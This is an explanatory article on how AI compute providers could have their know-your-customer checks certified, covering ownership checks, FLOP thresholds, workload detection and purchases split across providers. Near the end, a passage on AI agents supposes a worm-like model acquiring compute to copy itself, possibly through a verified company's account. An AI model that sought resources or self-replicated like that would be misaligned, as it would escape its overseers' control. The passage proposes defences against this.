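# Industry certification of customer verification by providers of AI training compute

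## What a certificate for customer verification would cover

Customer verification means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants a service for, and keeping that information current. Banks must do this by law, usually under the name "know your customer" (KYC). Since 2023, researchers have proposed that companies renting out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) do the same, at least for customers who want enough to train one of the largest AI models. Under a certification scheme, which industry could set up without legislation, an outside assessor would attest that a company's checks meet an agreed standard, and the company could then display a label saying so.

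### Who rents out compute

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, performed on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work in parallel for weeks or months. A frontier training run trains a model at or near the largest scale of its time. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run lasted 90 to 120 days, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that it cost $500 million to $1 billion, based on rental prices of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

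Buying the chips costs far more than renting them for a few months. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the first building on that site cost $3.9 billion and holds about 50,000 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would cost nearly $8 billion. A developer also pays for staff and for the experiments that precede the final training run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentator's review of the industry in 2026, puts the cost of a cutting-edge model at multiple billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

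Most AI developers therefore rent compute, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets basic computing resources and runs its own software on them. The largest compute providers are the "hyperscalers". Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although Meta has no cloud division. "Neoclouds" are younger, smaller companies that concentrate on AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and Epoch AI also lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and estimates that there are at least dozens more. Resellers get capacity from one provider and rent it to their own customers. Some are large companies, such as Microsoft, which resells capacity that it gets from neoclouds.

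A scheme confined to rented compute would cover something like half of the compute that five leading AI developers use, though the margins of error are wide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer used in December 2025, and its central estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, account for 2.9 million of these. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, by contrast, are part of companies that own enormous numbers of chips. For the compute outside the scheme, the provider and the customer belong to the same company, which would be vetting itself.

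Customer checks also reveal little about the biggest tenants. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at Abilene and knows that OpenAI is using them. The checks matter more for unknown customers and for familiar ones renting on someone else's behalf.

### From banking to compute

The international standard for bank checks on customers is *Recommendation 10* of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. Its Caribbean counterpart reproduces the text. A bank must verify the customer's identity from reliable, independent sources and identify the beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. It must also understand the purpose of the relationship and keep checking whether the customer's transactions fit what it knows. If it cannot do these things, it must refuse the account or end the relationship, and consider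 reporting the customer to the authorities. The US rule is summarised in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. It defines beneficial owners as anyone who holds 25% or more of a company, plus one person who controls it. Even in this mature system, banks can accept much of what customers tell them. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank may rely on what the customer's representative says about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. Since February 2026, it also need not repeat the ownership check every time an existing customer opens another account.

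Egan and Heim (2023) presented the first detailed plan for applying this to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, building on a suggestion from Microsoft. Their case rested partly on a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and no rule required American providers to identify their customers. Egan and Heim also worried that future models could be misused, for instance to help untrained people design biological weapons or to automate cyberattacks. They also wanted governments to know who was training the largest models.

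Egan and Heim preferred supervised renting to a ban on it. A seller cannot recall a chip once it has left the country, or control how it is later used. A provider that rents out computing power, by contrast, already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any moment, as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* also argues. The US government has since acted on part of the export problem, with a rule in force since 19 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

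*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, gives a broader account of the provider's job. They compare compute providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities for the state and deny boarding when the rules require it. In their scheme, a provider secures its infrastructure, keeps records, verifies what customers tell it and, in some cases, enforces rules by withholding compute. By their account, a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot establish what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

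A certificate could attest that a provider knows who its large customers are, who owns them, what they say they are doing and how much compute they have used. It could not certify the models those customers build. It also would not stop a customer that one provider has refused from spreading its purchases over several others, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as the main weakness of customer checks.

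### Who does what in a scheme

A trade association, a standards organisation or a group of providers could write the rules. These must set how much compute a customer must request before the checks apply, what evidence the provider must collect, and what it must do when the evidence is poor. The provider applies the rules to its customers and keeps the records. An outside organisation then examines the provider. It is called a monitoring body if the rules are a code of conduct, or a certification body if it awards certificates. An accreditor confirms that the outside organisation is competent and independent. A public authority may approve the rules, supervise the outside organisation or act on its findings, or it may have no role.

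One organisation often holds several of these roles. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade body with more than 400 member companies, writes a widely used data-centre standard and runs the certification programme for it, while the American National Standards Institute accredits the association. This overlap may be harmless for cabling, but it is harder to accept for customer checks, because the companies whose association wrote the rules lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

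A provider that joins a code of conduct accepts a written set of duties for as long as it is a member, but it can break them for years if nobody checks. A certificate records an assessor's judgment that the provider's procedures met a standard on a certain date, and it can be wrong within months. A scheme can use both, with the code setting the rules and the certificate serving as proof that the provider's procedures meet them. European data protection law provides for both.

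How far the state is involved is a separate choice.

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | A body that the industry chooses and pays | The same body, by withdrawing the mark or expelling the member |
| Co-regulation | The industry, often with public approval | A body that a public authority recognises or supervises | That body, with the authority behind it |
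| Direct regulation | A legislature or government agency | A public supervisor, often with help from private testers | The agency or the courts |

Egan and Heim wanted direct regulation, run by the US Department of Commerce and designed with industry. They pointed out that the voluntary safety commitments leading AI companies made in 2023 were unenforceable and unlikely to change the conduct of anyone outside that group. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after rating methods of governing AI models in use, rather than in training, under four political scenarios. Industry self-regulation comes out weakest and is the only scenario that blocks any method outright. It blocks three, because each depends on an attestation, which means little without a trusted third party to certify it. But the rating assumes self-regulation with no independent certifier, so the result is more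 an argument for including one in an industry scheme than an argument against such a scheme.

State involvement also leaves some problems unsolved. The EU's AI Act combines public enforcement with technical standards and a code of practice that industry helps to write, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that AI companies keep considerable discretion over how they comply. Meta declined to sign the code. Direct regulation also uses private assurance, as when FinCEN requires every bank's anti-money-laundering programme to include independent testing. An industry certifier for compute would therefore not be unusual within a public regime. It could begin as self-regulation and come under public supervision later.

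### What existing marks attest

Data centres and clouds already carry a good many certificates, and most of them concern the building or the management of the company.

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) writes the data centre standard ANSI/TIA-942. Assessors compare a facility's infrastructure with the standard and assign it one of four reliability levels. TIA counts over 1,000 certifications in more than 800 data centres across some 60 countries. It is preparing an AI addendum on high-speed cabling, cooling and electrical systems, due in mid-2027.

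The British standards body BSI has launched a Mark of Trust for data centres, made up of modules that a company can take in any order. BSI lists five modules: availability and physical protection (against fire, flood and intruders), business continuity, energy, water and carbon. The first holder that BSI names is BK Gulf, an engineering contractor in the United Arab Emirates that builds data centres, so anyone relying on the label would need to check the certificate's scope first.

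Companies can have their information security assessed under ISO 27001 or SOC 2. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies assess companies against it. SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not strictly a certificate, on a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over matters such as availability and confidentiality. Both are about protecting customers' data from other people, so a provider could satisfy either one while renting thousands of chips to a shell company without ever asking who owns it.

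ISO 42001 deals with AI, but it too assesses the organisation itself. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. Few specialist clouds have adopted it. Nine major neoclouds hold SOC 2 reports and none holds an ISO 42001 certificate, according to Spheron's *ISO 42001 GPU Cloud*, a 2026 blog post by a vendor. Amazon's cloud division, by contrast, obtained the certificate in November 2024. The SOC 2 figure suggests that young GPU clouds will pay for outside assurance when their buyers ask for it.

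There seems to be no comparable certification for customer verification itself. A limited search of the web, news and research papers up to December 2026 found no scheme that certifies a compute provider's checks on its customers, though it could have missed a private or very new one.

The closest existing scheme is Nvidia's, which gives selected clouds the status of official Nvidia Cloud Partner, along with a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports, citing Bloomberg, that companies in the region seeking that status must now enrol in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. This resembles certification because companies must meet a condition to receive a label and its benefits. But the software gathers information on the hardware, including each chip's location, and a customer who should not have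 access could still use a correctly located chip from another country.

Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has also drawn up a whitelist of approved customers in parts of Asia. The vetting covers who the buyer is and what it intends to do with the chips, but Nvidia judges its own customers privately, and the reported arrangement includes no outside assessor. The US government previously had its own approval, the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which let the Commerce Department clear individual data centres in advance to receive controlled chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule abolished it.

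## How a provider checks a customer who wants to train a large model

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal lists what a provider might have to do. They adapted the list from the duties of banks and offered it as a starting point for talks with industry.

Heim and Egan (2023) wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often built clusters to suit a particular customer. A provider can therefore question a customer who wants to train a large model before signing the contract.

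### The company and its owners

Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, governing documents and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would also record any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. Egan and Heim expect little difficulty, since a company will already have given most of this information to its bank.

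The definition of a beneficial owner comes from a separate FinCEN rule on company ownership. It uses the banking rule's 25% ownership threshold but covers everyone with substantial control over the company, not just one person. Shares held through other companies count, so someone who owns all of a holding company that owns 30% of the customer is a beneficial owner.

A customer can easily pass the 25% test without lying. If five unrelated investors hold 20% each, none of them qualifies by ownership, and the provider learns only who runs the company. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains a different test in US export law. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which one or more of them hold a total of 50% or more. The restrictions would therefore apply to a customer in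 which three blacklisted companies held 20% each, but a provider that looked only for 25% owners might never learn of them. The department suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Whatever happens to the rule, a certification standard would need to ask about smaller stakes too, at least when a blacklisted company holds them.

A provider needs to check a customer's nationality separately. Under US export guidance, as Mondaq summarises it, exporters should establish where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in China counts as Chinese for this purpose.

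The provider then checks what it has been told against company registries at home and abroad, and against official blacklists. Egan and Heim name the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies, the US Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions, and the Financial Action Task Force's list of high-risk countries, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

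A search of this kind checks only the names it is given, so a shell company with a clean record and a willing front man will pass. Egan and Heim hoped that FinCEN's ownership rule, due to start in January 2024, would make shells harder to use, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. Forged papers are another problem. Heim and colleagues point to a website that in early 2024 offered convincing pictures of fake identity cards, advertised as made with neural networks, and they expect the same methods could produce fake business documents.

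One suggestion for dealing with a rich and determined impostor is to borrow "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer or its owners. This would be far too expensive for ordinary cloud accounts, but it is affordable for the handful of customers who want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

Providers already collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack, as they stood in early 2024 or before. Between them, the policies covered names, contact details, government identity documents, bank and tax details, and the IP addresses customers logged in from. That is enough to bill someone and to investigate fraud. However, Heim and colleagues do not list ownership among the items collected, and a privacy policy describes what a provider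 may collect without committing the provider to verify it.

Newer demands on providers have come largely through chip supply. A US rule of January 2026 allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient carries out "rigorous" customer checks (Federal Register, 2026). Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department expects exporters to hold records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia has also told data-centre operators that non-Chinese companies must make up 51% of their business. To comply,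 an operator must know which of its customers are Chinese.

### Purpose and risk

Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level account of what the customer will do with the compute and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer will rent it to. They admit that the provider will struggle to verify the answer. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data, so a customer could describe its project as weather modelling and then train a language model.

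The provider can compare the order with what the customer says it will use the chips for. A company that only wants to serve an existing model to the public can run many copies, each on a fairly small group of chips, and spread them over several data centres. A company that asks for 30,000 chips on one fast network is probably planning to train a model. If it has said otherwise, the provider has reason to ask more questions.

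Certain facts should lead to closer scrutiny whatever the customer's stated purpose. Egan and Heim's list includes strong ties between a country of concern and the customer's owners, board or managers, large flows of data to or from such a country, and funding from an unclear source, which the customer might have to explain or lose access. The list also includes a request for much more compute than developers typically use for today's leading models, though any honest company about to train the next leading model would also make such a request.

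So a provider can use the list to decide whom to question, but not whom to refuse. In Egan and Heim's plan, the government defines the high-risk profiles and receives the reports. An industry scheme without government backing would need its own profiles and a rule for whom, if anyone, to notify when a customer fits one.

### Counting a customer's compute

A provider can work out a customer's total use from the chip-hours on its bills. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula, which it takes from Heim and colleagues:

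FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Here FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations, and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% in training because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The provider adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours on the customer's bills.

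The threshold in most of these proposals is 10²⁶ FLOP. It comes from a US executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report larger training runs, until the order's repeal in January 2025. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip at the time of the order, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. Completing the run in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, would require about 32,500 chips.

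Nvidia rates the B200, a newer chip that cloud providers now rent out, at roughly 2,250 trillion operations a second in the same number format, so it needs less than half as many chip-hours for the same work.

| Chip | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 70 million | 32,500 |
| H100 | 34% | 83 million | 38,200 |
| B200 | 40% | 31 million | 14,300 |

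Heim and Egan's estimate agrees with the first row. They calculated that a 60-day run at 40% utilisation would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Heim and colleagues later wrote that a 90-day run at 34% utilisation would take around 60,000 H100s. That figure is too high, because a run with that many chips would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, but it has to assume the utilisation. A customer with unusually efficient software could pass the threshold while the provider's estimate was still below it. To be certain that a customer using 16-bit numbers had stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would have to assume that every chip ran at full speed. On that assumption, the customer would reach the threshold after 28 million chip-hours on H100s. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers,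 and the provider can't tell from a bill which format the customer used.

A customer's total compute can also overstate how much went into the final training run. Developers run many experiments before and alongside that run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute could be two to four times what the final run takes. A customer billed for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that.

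These errors matter mainly for customers near the threshold, and Egan and Heim expect few of those, since most companies use far less compute and frontier developers use far more. For customers whose needs grow, they suggest alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the 90-day H100 run above, the alerts would come on days 45 and 72. A provider that waited for them would have taken well over $100 million from the customer before checking its identity, so for a large order it should complete the checks before signing the contract. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

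The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP quickly became outdated. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained on 100,000 chips for 90 days, which would come to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if each chip were as fast as an H100, and the real chips are probably faster. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to revise the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute. The US rule of November 2026 instead counts the combined speed of the chips a customer can access, with a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance. A customer who divides a run among several providers can stay below any threshold that each provider applies separately.

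### Telling training from other work

A customer can use a large amount of compute without training a model, because running a chatbot for millions of people (inference) can take as much compute as training one. Heim and colleagues call telling such jobs apart "workload classification" and describe several signals that do not require the provider to read code or data.

The simplest sign of training is the layout of the cluster, which the provider knows from the order. Training also exchanges little data with the internet, whereas inference involves a constant stream of short messages to and from many users' addresses. During training, thousands of chips perform the same operations at the same time and then pool their results before starting the next step, so network traffic and power use inside the cluster rise and fall together. Inference activity varies with user demand and is lower at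 night.

In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected such readings to run their services well. Providers see less when they rent out "bare metal", machines on which the customer controls all the software. Readings from inside the chip are then hard to get, though the provider still runs the network.

Heim and colleagues were cautious about accuracy. In the best results they cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university system correctly identified the type of AI model 95% of the time. Studies of this kind mostly used jobs that the researchers had run themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

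Later tests have done better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software used only nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled other work as training about 3% of the time. It did worse when the user disguised the training, and it caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest unfamiliar cases.

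The researchers' largest test of the detection software used eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. There is some reason to expect large runs to be easier to detect, because chips that train together have to communicate, and the software detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips at once. However, these results don't establish how well it would work on 30,000 chips.

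Rahman and Tajdari's method also depends on honest readings. A customer who rents chips normally controls its own programs and not the machine underneath, so the provider can trust what it records. An outsider examining the provider is worse off, because the provider could alter the readings or replay old ones. Two other studies look at measurements that do not pass through the provider's software:

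- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that their software had not met before. An inspector would need physical access to the hardware to do this.
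- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power use of an entire facility. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that takes two readings a second. The power data came from a simulation.

These studies make it plausible that a provider can recognise a large training run when the customer is not hiding it, but they do not justify cutting off a customer based only on the software's output. Heim and colleagues propose a more modest use, in which the customer declares what it is doing, the software checks the declaration, and staff follow up if the result contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive.

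The distinction between training and inference may also be getting weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it may not stay clear enough to base rules on, as developers gain more from fine-tuning finished models and from giving models more compute while they answer. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model writes many answers, much as it would for users, and the developer's software then adjusts the model according to how well those answers scored. A standard that applied to total compute would avoid arguments about what counts as "training", but providers would also have to check some companies that only serve a lot of users.

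Confidential computing uses protected areas inside a chip to keep a customer's code and data hidden even from the provider. The provider can still estimate how much compute the customer is using, because it knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, but it can't confirm the purpose by looking inside the job. The same technology might eventually help with these checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how customers could use it to prove particular facts about a job, such as that it had not used a certain dataset, without revealing the rest. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

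### After the contract

After passing every check, a customer may start training on chips it rented for inference, sell spare capacity to someone else, or come under new ownership. Egan and Heim want providers to watch for contracts that grow beyond the stated project and for use that does not match the stated purpose. The signals described above could reveal a switch from inference to training. But a change of ownership does not show up in power or network readings, so the provider will learn of it only if it asks again, searches the registries again, or has a contract that requires the customer to report it.

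The November 2026 rule requires some providers to get US authorisation for such changes. According to National Law Review, a foreign data centre needs it if it later starts using American chips to give Chinese companies more compute than the rule allows, even though the chips are already installed.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could become a kind of customer that banking rules never had to consider. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They want providers to verify that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That check might stop an agent that had invented a company, but it wouldn't stop one using the account of a real, verified company, whether with permission or with stolen login details.

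Fraud detection seems a better defence in that case. Heim and Egan note that cloud companies already look for stolen access keys and for customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. An agent might also buy far too little compute to trigger checks meant for runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For large orders, a standard could require a named employee of the customer to confirm the purchase through a channel the agent does not control.

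When a customer fails a check, the provider can refuse the order or close the account. For less serious cases, Heim and colleagues suggest reducing the customer's capacity or pausing a job while the provider investigates. They propose that providers report to the government only when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which keeps most customers' information private. Egan and Heim want a record of every decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold. The denials are especially useful to anyone who later examines the provider, because a provider that has never turned a customer away may have had no customers it needed to refuse, or may not have checked them properly.

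Some of this evidence is much harder to fake than the rest. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can falsify many of their personal and contact details but would find it extremely difficult or impossible to alter billing data. Customers can disguise power and network patterns, though doing so would probably slow their computing. The provider keeps all of these records, so an outsider also has to consider whether the provider has changed them.

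| Step | What an outsider could inspect | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Incorporation papers, tax number, list of directors | The papers are forged, or someone else gives the orders |
| Find the beneficial owners | Ownership chart, identity documents | A front man holds the shares, or the real owners each hold less than 25% |
| Search registries and blacklists | Dated search results | The provider searched for a false name |
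| Record the purpose | The customer's signed statement | The statement is untrue |
| Examine high-risk cases | Risk rating, questions asked, answers received | The provider asked too little, or never rated the customer as high-risk |
| Count compute | Bills, chip allocation logs, the provider's calculation | The assumed utilisation is wrong, or the customer also rents elsewhere |
| Watch for changes in use | Power and network readings, alerts, notes on follow-up | The customer disguised its work, or the provider edited the readings |
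| Report or refuse | Reports sent, orders refused, accounts closed | The provider missed a suspicious customer, so there is no record |

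## Purchases divided among providers and resold compute

A provider's checks cover only what a customer does with that provider. Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three providers. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is over the usual threshold, but no single provider has a reason to start a full check. An auditor who visits each provider will find complete records and working alerts, and can honestly pass all three.

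A customer may also appear under several names. A parent company's subsidiaries in different countries can each rent compute separately, and two companies with no shareholder in common can work for the same person. A provider has a fair chance of noticing this if all the companies rent from it. Egan and Heim think that providers' existing fraud prevention probably looks for one entity posing as several customers. Heim and colleagues consider a training run spread over one provider's data centres relatively easy to detect, since the provider can see all of them. Neither method works when the companies rent from different providers.

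A provider that sells through a reseller may not know who uses its compute. It can identify every shareholder of the reseller and still not know whether 10,000 chips serve five hundred small firms or one large one, and each further reseller adds another contract between the provider and the user. The customer identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 also covered American providers' foreign resellers, according to Heim and colleagues. An industry code could do something similar by contract, with each reseller agreeing to check its own customers and to hold any that resell to the same duty. But resellers will be reluctant to give their customer lists to a provider that could sell to those customers directly. They might be more willing to give them to a neutral body.

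### Structuring in banking

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by breaking up large sums across accounts or days, a practice called structuring. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, banks filed far more reports and customers became more evasive. If compute customers behave similarly, a lack of split orders today is weak evidence of what they would do once someone enforced a threshold.

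Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Egan and Heim attribute the offence to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which amended it. Breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is illegal even if the customer earned the money honestly.

An industry code can require a contract clause in which customers declare what compute they and their affiliates rent elsewhere for the same project. The code can't create a crime, but the clause could let the provider end the contract if the declaration was false. Detecting a false declaration would still require comparing records from different providers. Banks all report to FinCEN, which can connect their reports. An industry scheme would need its own central body to receive providers' records.

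### The cost of dividing a training run

A training run is harder to split among providers than a cash deposit is to split among banks, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model and the links between data centres are far slower than those inside them. Newer training methods let each site work alone for longer and exchange much less data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, conclude that these methods make splitting a run among providers significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

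Policy debates often confuse distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, with decentralised training, in which many people contribute their own machines and nobody is in charge. A customer dividing its order among cloud companies would be doing distributed training, but much of the published evidence on training over the internet concerns something closer to decentralised training.

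That evidence shows fast progress from a small base. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research describes training a model with 8.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) over 40 days. Volunteers provided the 330 machines, which mostly had consumer chips and joined and left throughout the run. They processed 63% as much training data as a central cluster of H100s with the same computing power. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model, also trained over the internet by anyone who wished to join. It performed competitively with centrally trained models of similar size, although the comparison is loose because training data and methods differed. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold.

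Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that decentralized networks will gather enough chips this decade.

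This is only mildly reassuring about rented clusters. A customer that divides an order among cloud companies does not need to recruit volunteers and gets large numbers of good chips at every site. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary wide-area links. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that large operators are also starting to connect data centres in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculated that fibre linking 23 very large sites would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most five days to a 100-day run. However, that plan is for a company that builds its own sites, and a customer renting from several rival clouds would have trouble laying private cables between them without drawing questions about their purpose.

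The penalty is larger over ordinary internet links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training over such links costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. The figure comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and it assumes many small sites, so using a few large ones might cost less. A customer that no provider would knowingly serve might pay the extra cost, although an honest developer would not.

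Heim and colleagues suggest that splitting purchases would be impractical because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer trying to train the next generation unnoticed would need more than ten providers with spare capacity. That seems right for someone trying to overtake the frontier. Someone who only wants to match an existing model would face a much smaller obstacle, and such a model could still be dangerous if misused.

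### What a shared register would hold

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers report large jobs, and who is running them, to each other or to a central body. The reports would identify customers by identifiers instead of legal names. Each customer's jobs would then be added up, and the customer would be flagged for inspection if the total was too high. They accept many false alarms because they think an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run. They also suggest that providers might be willing to start exchanging this information before any regulator exists.

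They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. That may be true of a whole training run, but a smaller company could host part of one, and there are dozens of neoclouds. They also concede that their method, which relies partly on detecting data traffic between sites, would fail if separate sites could train a model together while exchanging almost no data. A register that also matched customers by ownership would have a second way to link them.

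Such a register could be quite small. Providers would have to report orders well below the threshold for full checks, or the pieces of a divided order would not appear in it. The table shows one possible design.

| Entry | What it is for | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded identifiers for the customer, its parent company and its beneficial owners | Connecting related customers | The register's operator |
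| Compute used and on order, month by month | Adding up a customer's total | The operator; a provider learns only whether the total calls for full checks |
| Number and type of chips available at one time | Noticing a large run early, including one that moves between providers | The operator |
| Whether the customer resells, and coded identifiers for its own large customers | Finding the real user | The operator, and the monitoring body during an audit |

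The register could omit prices, code, training data and any description of the model, but it would need a way to avoid counting chips twice. For instance, when Microsoft resells capacity from a neocloud, the neocloud would report Microsoft as its customer, and Microsoft would report the company that uses the chips.

A provider could query the register when it had received a large order and the customer had agreed to the search, much as a lender asks permission before checking a credit record. The result would be either that the order can proceed or that the provider must carry out full checks first. Government agencies could get access through a legal order, or under terms the members had agreed on and disclosed to their customers.

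Even this answer lets a provider infer that a customer is renting a lot of compute elsewhere, if the customer needs full checks on a modest order. A competitor might find that useful because there are so few frontier developers. The operator could make the inference less certain by also choosing some customers for full checks at random.

Coding the identifiers gives customers only limited protection. Company registration numbers are public, so anyone who knew the coding method could apply it to every number in a registry and look for matches. To prevent this, the operator would need to keep a secret key, or providers could use private set intersection, as Egan and Heim suggest. These cryptographic methods let two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one version, each provider encrypts its own list with a secret key, then encrypts the other's encrypted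 list. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code, while the other entries stay unreadable. Related methods can also add up figures attached to the matches, such as compute used.

All of these methods compare exact values. If one provider records an owner's passport number and another records only a name, the comparison will find no match, so a certification standard would have to specify which identifiers to collect and in what format. Cryptography also can't reveal an owner hidden behind a front man. Two companies that hide the same owner behind different people will look unconnected in the register, just as they do to each provider.

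### What banks share

Banks have faced the same problem with customers who look harmless to any one bank, and the United States and Singapore have both passed laws that let banks share information about customers.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows US financial institutions to exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Each must first notify FinCEN and check that the other has done so. Participation is voluntary, and the law protects institutions that follow the rules from lawsuits over what they share. Compute providers are not financial institutions, so they would need a separate law to get the same protection.

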